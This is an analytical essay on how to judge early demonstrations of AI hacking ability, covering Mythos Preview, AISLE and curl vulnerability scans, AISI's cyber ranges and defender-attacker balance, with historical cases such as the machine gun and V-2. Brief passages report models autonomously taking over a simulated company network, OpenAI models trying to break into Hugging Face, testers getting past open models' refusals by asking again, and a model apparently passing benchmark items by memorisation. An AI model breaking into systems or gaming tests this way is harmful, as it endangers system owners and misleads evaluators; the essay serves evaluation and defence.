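**The AISLE test.** AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, tested smaller models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving the relevant code to eight cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One small model worked out the whole problem, while another called the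 code robust.

This test was much easier than searching a codebase blind, because Fort gave each model the flawed FreeBSD function, explained what it did and pointed out which value came from the network. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes this criticism, and Fort had said explicitly that the test did not show models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had repaired the code. Fort reran the test with six models, three times each on the flawed and repaired versions. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

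In a blind search, nearly all the code is sound, so even a low error rate on sound code can produce more false alarms than real findings. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones produces ten real findings and 6,660 false alarms. Most sound code would probably cause fewer mistakes than repaired code, which is unusually hard to judge. But even if the model wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of sound functions, false alarms would outnumber real findings by about 50 to one.

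Someone has to sort through those alarms. Mythos Preview can do some of this itself by trying to build an exploit for each suspected flaw. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why so few of the model's reports are false.

AISLE's own record is better evidence for Fort's case. Since mid-2025 the company has found more than 180 vulnerabilities, all confirmed by outsiders, using various models inside a system that narrows the search and checks the results. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort asked critics to judge this record separately from the experiments with small models. The record shows that people with a good system and enough expertise could find serious flaws using earlier models, but not that those models could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

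curl is a free program for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a scan of curl by the AI model Mythos Preview in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The report from the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counted three false positives and one ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and he called the hype "primarily marketing".

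The maintainers had already fixed two to three hundred bugs that other AI tools had found over the previous eight to ten months. The scan therefore tested what Mythos Preview could find after those tools had caught the easier bugs, but not what it would find in code they hadn't checked. It was also a single scan, run by someone outside the project.

Later searches kept finding flaws in curl:

- In June, Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found six of them.
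- In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. Within days, according to Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE found six more.
- In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The maintainers rated it "high", a level they had given only two other flaws since 2021.
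- In November, OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

One scan of curl listed no flaws, but that did not mean none were left. The tools, instructions and budget around a model seem to matter a lot, so it is hard to attribute success or failure to the model alone.

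Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview is clearly better at building exploits, but thinks its gains in finding flaws lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. This fits the record better than the view of the security writer Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he goes further than this evidence allows by calling the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". If Epoch AI is right, cheaper models had already made the search for flaws dangerous, and the new danger from Mythos Preview comes mainly from turning flaws into working attacks.

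### Someone willing to cause harm gets access

According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A modest gain in capability can be dangerous even if it gives no one a new motive to attack, because plenty of people already want to steal data or extort money.

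The gain matters most to people who want to cause harm but lack the skill. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes government hackers as having large teams and some of the world's most advanced tools, while cyberterrorists have historically had little technical ability. A model that can do a competent professional's work adds more to a group that has no such professional than to a government team.

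A developer can keep such groups out for a while by restricting access to the model. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

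Some open models hardly need such changes. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the savings are worthless if the model can't finish the task. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

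AISI warned that its estimate of the gap does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. In July, three months after Anthropic's announcement, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network but could not complete any of the exploits in ExploitBench. Hostile groups could then easily get a model for attacking weak networks, but restrictions still kept most of them from using the models that were best at building exploits.

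### Defenders do not adapt first

Anthropic's partners had a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in important software in about a month.

Other defenders may not need the best model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes security companies that combine several models, including cheaper open ones, to find bugs and analyse malicious software. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fended them off with the help of open-weight models, though it took real effort.

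However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
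| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still open tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic counts only the repairs it knows about. However, the table leaves out flaws that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* calculated that only 9.8 per cent of all findings had been reported to maintainers five months into the project.

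Open flaws are less dangerous than their number suggests if most are as minor as those in curl's November batch. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, and other people with capable models are searching the same code. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a repair, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix, and attackers can do the same.

Defenders now receive more vulnerability reports than they have the people to handle. curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all reports in July. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public to get more help, although Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. The premise that defenders do not adapt first is therefore well supported for much open-source software.

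### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, says defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Martin reports two main reasons. The first is that an attacker's exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal, while defenders often can't tell whether an action has made them safer. The second is that a failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, while a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect.

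This argument is convincing for work on live systems. It is weaker for finding and fixing flaws before a program is released, because developers can also test whether an exploit still works, and a bad draft patch harms nobody. The risk returns when thousands of organisations have to install the finished patch on systems they must keep running.

Lohn collected nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but to do so they must get past every layer of defence.

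Adding steps to an attack gives less protection against more reliable models. Suppose a defender adds eight steps to a 32-step attack. The chance of finishing falls by more than half, from 3.4 to 1.5 per cent, for a model that is 90 per cent reliable per step, but only from 52 to 45 per cent for one that is 98 per cent reliable. The extra steps still help against the better model if they make failures more likely to raise an alarm.

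Cost could favour attackers or defenders. Withers judged in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that this could change if the best models became expensive to run, because a defender would have to check every system while an attacker could spend the same money on one promising target. Fort replies in effect that defenders can scan everything with cheap models if they have a good system for checking the results. Defenders also benefit when software is shared, since one repair to curl can protect billions of installations once people update them.

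Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and the NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. Large software makers have probably gained the most, because they can find flaws in their own code and pay people to fix them. A small company has to wait for other people's patches and then install them safely, often with few staff. According to Axios, at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Chismon advised starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports about threats, while continuing to improve security "the traditional way".

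## What an early demonstration does and does not show

A demonstration is a reported case of a system doing a task, in a test, a showcase or the real world. One genuine success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same system might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another attempt. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's harder range, "Cooling Tower", but a newer one did. The model's earlier successes on "The Last Ones" would still prove that it could do that task, whatever later tests found.

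A success proves only that the system can do the task as the testers ran it. From those earlier successes, AISI rightly concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks after someone had given it access. The institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, described the same model as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". *How good is Mythos?* noted that the outside tests did not support that description.

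After a first success, nobody yet knows how often the system can repeat it, how much each success costs, or whether it would also succeed against defended targets. Repeating the test gives better estimates of reliability and cost. But if the test has no defenders, running it again will not show how the system would do against them.

### What ten attempts can show

AISI usually gives a model about ten attempts at a range, too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The table gives 95 per cent intervals, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

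| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

When a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the lower limit is the success rate that would give it a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more successes, and the upper limit is the rate that would give it a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer.

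In the first results on "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview had three successes and GPT-5.5 had two. These results can't show which model was better, because two models with the same true success rate of 25 per cent would get different counts about four times in five.

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds 31 per cent of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one in 40 such tests. To rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need to see almost 370 failures in a row.

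Uncertainty about reliability also makes the cost uncertain, since the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt costs $100, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with an average cost of about $150 to $1,500 per success.

These intervals describe only what would happen if the testers repeated the same test. Ten runs on one network are still a sample of one network, so they don't show how the model would do on others. If that network has an unusual weakness, a model may succeed there every time and fail everywhere else.

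### How much a success should change an estimate

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a success on one test should raise the estimated chance that a system can do something harder. Suppose a forecaster initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that a new system can beat defended targets. A system that can beat them has a 90 per cent chance of passing a certain test, and a system that can't has a 30 per cent chance. If the new system passes, the forecaster's estimate should rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

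Imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 100 that can beat defended targets, 90 pass the test. Of the 900 that can't, 270 pass. That makes 360 passes, and 90 of them, or 25 per cent, come from systems that can beat defended targets. As a formula,

chance after a success = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25.

The success raises the chance that the system can beat defended targets from 10 to 25 per cent, so it probably can't. A forecaster who started from a different probability would end with a different one. The next table keeps the 10 per cent starting probability and changes the test.

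| Test | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance after a success | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Easier | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Much harder to pass without the ability | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Original, with a tight token budget | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |

Success on an easier test is weaker evidence of an ability because more systems without the ability pass. If systems with and without the ability passed equally often, success would not be evidence that a system has it.

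In the last row, a tight budget makes both kinds of system pass a third as often as before. A success is just as convincing as on the original test, because capable systems are still three times as likely to pass. A failure now lowers the chance that the system is capable only from 10 to 8 per cent, whereas on the original test it lowered it to 1.6 per cent. A failure is therefore weak evidence when the testers gave the model little help, though it can be strong evidence when the test was thorough.

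Applying the rule again for every run would be a mistake. One success in the original test triples the odds, so a forecaster who treated twelve successes as independent evidence would go from 10 per cent to over 99.99 per cent. But a system that passes once because nobody is defending the network will pass the next eleven times for the same reason. For a question about defended targets, twelve successes on one undefended range are not much stronger evidence than one.

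### Why tests can understate ability

Elicitation is how testers draw out what a model can do, including the tools, prompts, computing budget and number of attempts they give it. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows for each narrow task. It also uses a simple scaffold for the narrow tasks, which lowers success rates further.

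A low token cap can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the range in the December 2026 news, used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished, unless the model had found a shorter route. A cap of 2.5 million would probably have stopped all of them, and the testers would have recorded that the model could not do the task.

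Testing an early checkpoint has a similar effect, because people then judge the finished model by a weaker version, as happened with Mythos Preview. Tests of a model working alone also leave out the person who might direct a real attack. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but thought that human guidance could improve the results.

### Why tests can overstate ability

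Most cyber ranges have no active defenders, so a model can succeed on them without avoiding detection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 per cent on individual network-attack tasks but only 52 per cent on evasion tasks. The model is therefore likely to do better on an unwatched network than on a closely watched one.

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answers. Mythos Preview probably did this on some problems in SWE-bench Verified. About 16 per cent of the test's problems are faulty, and the model could not have scored 93.9 per cent without passing many of them. In one faulty problem, the automatic check requires a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail by choosing a different name.

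Anthropic had played down memorisation based on an AI judge's estimates of how likely the model was to have memorised each solution. *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree that casts doubt on this method. If the judge is wrong even some of the time, gains that come entirely from memory can look genuine. The newsletter suggests asking the model to explain the solution from the problem description alone, without seeing the code. A model that got the specific details right would probably be remembering them, though it might guess some.

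Testers can reduce the effect of memorisation by using recent material. OpenAI reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, gives the model's score as 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the gap may come from the model's memory of older exploits. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each factor contributes.

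Hand-picked examples mislead in a different way, because they leave out the failures. Suppose a model searches 1,000 programs and finds a serious flaw in ten. Ten detailed case studies would look impressive, but readers who didn't know about the other 990 programs couldn't tell how often the model succeeds. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described many new flaws the model had found. *How good is Mythos?* left these cases out of its estimates because they gave no numerical comparison with publicly available models.

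News reports also tend to pick the most striking run. Constantin's headline said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy in five hours. That was the fastest of twelve runs, and the median run took about three times as long.

### The Zero Energy result

The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the range with "The Last Ones", which had weaker security and a planted route.

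Zorz describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines automatically looks for attacks. Each model began on a computer outside the company's systems, with a connection to the network but no login details.

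AISI told the models to take control of the Windows machines in the research section and to prove it by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password. It gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
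| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Excluding that run makes little difference. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent, and counting the interrupted run as a failure reduces that lower limit to 62 per cent.

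On this network, both new models were reliable, and an attack cost a few hundred dollars. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence, since it might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. Still, all of the older model's attempts failed and all of the newer models' completed runs succeeded, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked much smaller on Irregular's individual tasks. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent on network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but barely changed on evasion. Small gains can decide whether a model finishes a long attack. But the new models may also have gained a skill that short tasks don't measure. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own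 tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A record of where GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck would help show which explanation is right.

The result is weaker evidence about defended networks. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards and, more importantly, with no security team watching. The median attack took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team a lot of time to notice and respond.

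AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have used flaws that software makers had since fixed.

An error in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The success therefore shows that the models could take over the research section once they had some internal access, but not that they could have gained that access on their own. If all three models worked on the same faulty network, the comparison between them is still fair. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the error did not make the range easy.

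Some differences from a real company made the test harder. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. It also had no real users for an attacker to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that collect in large companies. Many real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy, though they may be harder to move through unnoticed.

A Stanford study tested an AI agent in live company environments, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The agent did better than most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a network with its owner's permission. This supports the view that skills measured on ranges carry over to real systems. It is weaker evidence about hostile attacks, because defenders may respond differently to an authorised test than to a real intruder.

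### What AISI expected and how officials read the result

AISI's chief executive did not say when he had expected the range to be beaten, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that this had not been expected until 2027, according to Geo News. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, so that expectation was wrong by at least seven weeks and possibly by more than a year. The forecast presumably concerned the range as AISI had designed it. The router error made the actual range easier, so it may account for some of the surprise.

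Geo News also quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, because better tools, larger budgets or human help could have improved their performance. But the results are not a minimum for how well the models would do against real, defended networks, where a security team and protections this network lacked could make them do worse.

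The same institute saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow. Three models from one company on one range can't show much about future progress in either direction. AISI plans to test other companies' models.

AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that level out. The models met most of the rating's criterion on attack strategies, since they clearly had only a high-level goal and AISI saw them devise new techniques. The criterion also requires a hardened target, and it is unclear whether a network with no security team, some protections switched off and a faulty router counts as one. Irregular did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against fully hardened targets in its own tests.

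The NCSC responded on the day of the announcement with a post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against reading it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. It also expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection would help only if they responded in time.

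The NCSC treats the result as strong evidence about weaker networks and limited evidence about the best-defended ones, which is reasonable. It also considered who would have access to the ability, and expects comparable open-weight models during 2027 because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. It told organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

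The NCSC's first recommendation was to remove unnecessary systems from the internet and to patch the rest within hours. Zero Energy provides little direct support for that advice, because the router error let the models skip the outward-facing machines. The attacks on real organisations in autumn 2026, which exploited familiar weaknesses, are better evidence for it.

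## Weapons judged by their first demonstrations

It is too early to know how well people have judged the first demonstrations of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. For older weapons, we can compare what the demonstrations showed, and what informed people concluded, with what happened later, and look for what the demonstrations lacked. These famous cases are not a fair sample of all new weapons, so they show how such judgements go wrong but not how often.

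### The machine gun before 1914

Armies tested machine guns for decades before the First World War, though popular histories often say that generals ignored them until then. Spartacus Educational's *The Machine-Gun* describes a British trial in 1870 in which an early type, the Gatling gun, fired 616 shots in two minutes and hit the target with 369. In 1883 Hiram Maxim invented a gun that used the energy of each shot to keep firing.

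The evidence from real wars was mixed. *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War* (Kenny, 2017) describes how poorly machine guns served the British in the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The guns often jammed, the Boers stayed behind cover, and at the Battle of Modder River enemy fire destroyed one battalion's machine guns in less than five minutes.

Machine guns did much better in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, which several Western armies sent officers to watch. The British general Ian Hamilton reported that a Japanese position with one machine gun had beaten off five determined attacks. But Japanese infantry also captured trenches that Russian troops were defending with machine guns, and Japan won the war. Many observers concluded that attackers would still win if they accepted heavy losses.

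Major N. R. McMahon, chief instructor at the British Army's shooting school, wanted each battalion to have six machine guns instead of two, and light ones that attacking soldiers could carry. The General Staff refused. In 1910 one of its members, Brigadier General Lancelot Kiggell, wrote that "victory is won actually by the bayonet", or by the fear of it. The official history of the war later blamed the Treasury for the shortage of guns, but Kenny cites the historian Dominick Graham, who found that a War Office finance official had offered more guns and the head of the General Staff had turned them down.

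The army also gave its crews little practice. It allowed each gun 3,500 rounds a year for training, enough for about seven minutes of continuous fire.

From late 1914, unbroken trench lines in France and Belgium left attackers no way around the machine guns. Armies then built many more of them and used them better, for example by grouping them and firing over the heads of their own advancing troops. According to 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015), the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front on the Marne in 1914 and 31.5 in the same area in 1918. Observers before the war had seen that the weapon was deadly, but they had never seen it used in such numbers or with such tactics.

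Some popular stories exaggerate how badly the British misjudged the machine gun. Many books quote Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British army in France, as calling it "a much over-rated weapon". Kenny traces the phrase to a hostile officer's memoir and compares it with what Haig wrote in April 1915, when he opposed one plan for regrouping the guns but said that each battalion needed at least four.

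Germany and Britain both began the war with about two machine guns per battalion. The Germans had six guns per regiment, and a regiment had three battalions. The Western Front Association's *The Evolution Of The Machine-Gun* repeats another common error, that the Germans had six per battalion. The German guns seemed more numerous because crews could use all six together. Artillery, not machine guns, caused most of the war's deaths.

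### Aircraft against warships

In July 1921 American aircraft sank the Ostfriesland, a captured German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, gave an account of the trial three months later. As commander of the Navy's aircraft there, he recorded the bombs as follows:

| Weight of bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|
| 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
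| 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| About 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

None of the 16 direct hits did fatal damage. The 2,000-pound bombs sank the ship by exploding in the water beside it and breaking open the hull.

The trial was much easier than a battle. The ship was at anchor in good weather, with no crew to repair damage, no one firing back and no fighters to protect it. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* adds that looters had left most of the watertight doors open, so the ship was filling with water before the last attack. A competent crew, it argues, could easily have contained the damage from the first day. The Army's bomber crews, under General Billy Mitchell, also ignored orders to stop after a hit and let inspectors go aboard.

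A harder test in the same series drew less attention. Aircraft had to find an old battleship, the Iowa, in a large area of sea and drop dummy bombs on it as it zigzagged slowly. They dropped 80 bombs and scored two hits. Johnson calculated that 15 of the bombs would have hit a ship the size of the Ostfriesland, and pointed out that near misses could also sink a ship.

Mitchell's supporters said that aircraft had made the battleship obsolete, but a joint board of the Army and Navy disagreed. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force mentions only the board's view that battleships were still "the backbone of the fleet", but Dominion's *Chief Defence at Sea* (1921) reported that the board also urged the country to develop its air services. Time quotes a more dismissive Navy report, which called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet" and did not regard the aeroplane as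 a serious menace to it.

Johnson's own assessment was more useful, because he listed what aircraft still lacked. The United States had no aircraft carriers, heavy bombers could not have landed on one, and engines and navigation were unreliable. He wrote that aircraft would not seriously threaten ships more than 200 miles from shore until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. He added that the trial had not included torpedo aircraft and that there was little reliable information about them.

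Twenty years later, those limits had mostly gone. On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The National Park Service reports that by the end of the first attack the Arizona was a burning wreck, the Oklahoma had capsized, the West Virginia had sunk and the California was sinking. These ships were in harbour, and the Ostfriesland had been at anchor, so people could still argue that a battleship at sea would survive.

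Three days later, 84 aircraft from bases in Indochina attacked the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Both ships were manned, armed and free to manoeuvre. Royal Navy (2025) says they dodged more than 40 torpedoes, but they had no air cover, and torpedoes sank them both. More than 840 men died. Royal Navy (2021) describes them as the first capital ships (the largest warships) lost at sea to air power.

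Mitchell was right that aircraft would defeat battleships, but partly for the wrong reasons. He thought torpedoes were inefficient because explosive made up less of their weight than of a bomb's. The joint board was right about the aircraft of 1921, but its judgement became less accurate as aircraft improved. Johnson's list was a better guide than either verdict, because anyone could check each year which of its limits remained.

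### The submarine before September 1914

Britain went to war in 1914 with more submarines than any other country, despite the popular story that its admirals dismissed the submarine as "underhand, unfair and damned un-English", a phrase usually attributed to Admiral Arthur Wilson. Admiral John Fisher had predicted in 1904 that submarines would bring an "immense impending revolution" in naval war. In June 1914 Admiral Percy Scott wrote to The Times that they had made battleships useless, and several other officers publicly ridiculed the idea.

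The sceptics had some evidence. Submarines were slow underwater and could not stay there long, and accidents had killed several crews in peacetime. In August 1914 Germany sent ten submarines into the North Sea to look for the British fleet. They sank no ships, and two did not return.

Six weeks later, on 22 September, a single German submarine, U-9, sank the British cruisers Aboukir, Hogue and Cressy in about an hour and a half, killing more than 1,400 men. The August patrol had been a very poor guide to the danger of submarines, but the September attack was not typical either. The cruisers were old, they were moving slowly in a straight line without destroyers to protect them, and two of them had stopped to rescue survivors. Warships soon learned to move faster, change course often and sail with escorts. German submarines never sank a modern British battleship during that war.

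Submarines did far more damage to merchant shipping than to warships in the First World War. Before the war, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, doubted that a civilised country would use submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. In April 1917 alone, Germany sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, mostly with submarines. Britain then began grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys, and losses fell. Naval exercises before the war had mainly tested submarines against warships, so they could not show how dangerous submarines would be once a government used them against merchant ships.

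### Atomic energy from 1933 to 1945

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each nucleus that split released much more energy than the proton had carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced.

In September 1933, Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that bombarding atoms with protons was a very poor way of producing energy, which was correct. He also said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was wrong about this because he generalized from one inefficient method to all possible methods.

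The 1932 experiment did not produce a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus more easily. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases more neutrons, those can split further nuclei. In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, and physicists confirmed the following year that the splitting releases extra neutrons.

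If each split nucleus causes k more to split, the number splitting after n rounds is k^n. When k is 2, 80 rounds give about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, those rounds take less than a millionth of a second. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Data on how efficiently protons split lithium could not have revealed this threshold, because a chain reaction is a different process.

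In August 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech, two atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The V-2 rocket

In October 1942 Germany successfully flew the V-2 for the first time. The rocket could carry a bomb about 200 miles. The British had to judge it without seeing a launch. In June 1943 their evidence was mainly reports from agents, remarks by captured German generals and aerial photographs of large rocket-shaped objects at a research site on the Baltic coast.

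Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought such a rocket was impractical and that the objects might be a hoax. Britain's own rockets burned solid fuel, and British experts assumed the German one did too. A solid-fuel rocket with that range would have had to be enormous. But the V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which gave it that range at a weight of about 13 tons.

Several people who believed in the V-2 rocket also misjudged it. Some British estimates put its warhead at up to ten tons, but it weighed about one. V-2s first hit London in September 1944 and killed about 2,700 people in Britain over the following months, but they did not change the course of the war.

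British doubts about whether the V-2 rocket could fly were wrong, but it would have been reasonable to doubt that it was worth building. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that V-2s and Germany's other "wonder weapons" did less for its war effort than the ordinary weapons it could have built with the same resources.

### Bombers and British cities

People in the 1930s had good reason to fear bombers. In June 1917 German aircraft killed 162 people in London in one daylight raid. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through".

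By 1937 British planners had turned this fear into a forecast. They assumed that Germany might drop about 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, and that each ton would kill or injure 50 people, a third of them fatally. The total was

600 × 60 × 50 = 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths.

A group of psychiatrists added that three to four million people might suffer panic or other mental breakdowns in the first six months.

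| | Forecast for 60 days | The Blitz, September 1940 to May 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of bombs | 36,000 tons | About 40,000 tons |
| Deaths | 600,000 | About 43,000 |
| Deaths per ton | 17 | About 1 |

German bombers took eight months to drop the tonnage the planners had expected in two, and each ton killed far fewer people than predicted. Air attacks killed only about 60,000 civilians in Britain over the whole war. The expected wave of mental breakdowns did not happen.

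The figure of 50 casualties per ton gave too much weight to the deadliest raids on London. Over the whole First World War, about 300 tons of bombs caused about 4,800 casualties in Britain, or 16 per ton. Using that average would have cut the forecast to about 190,000 deaths, which was still far too high. By 1940 people had shelters, many children had left the cities, and a blackout made targets harder to find. Fighters and radar had also caused such heavy losses in daylight raids that the Germans switched mainly to less accurate night bombing.

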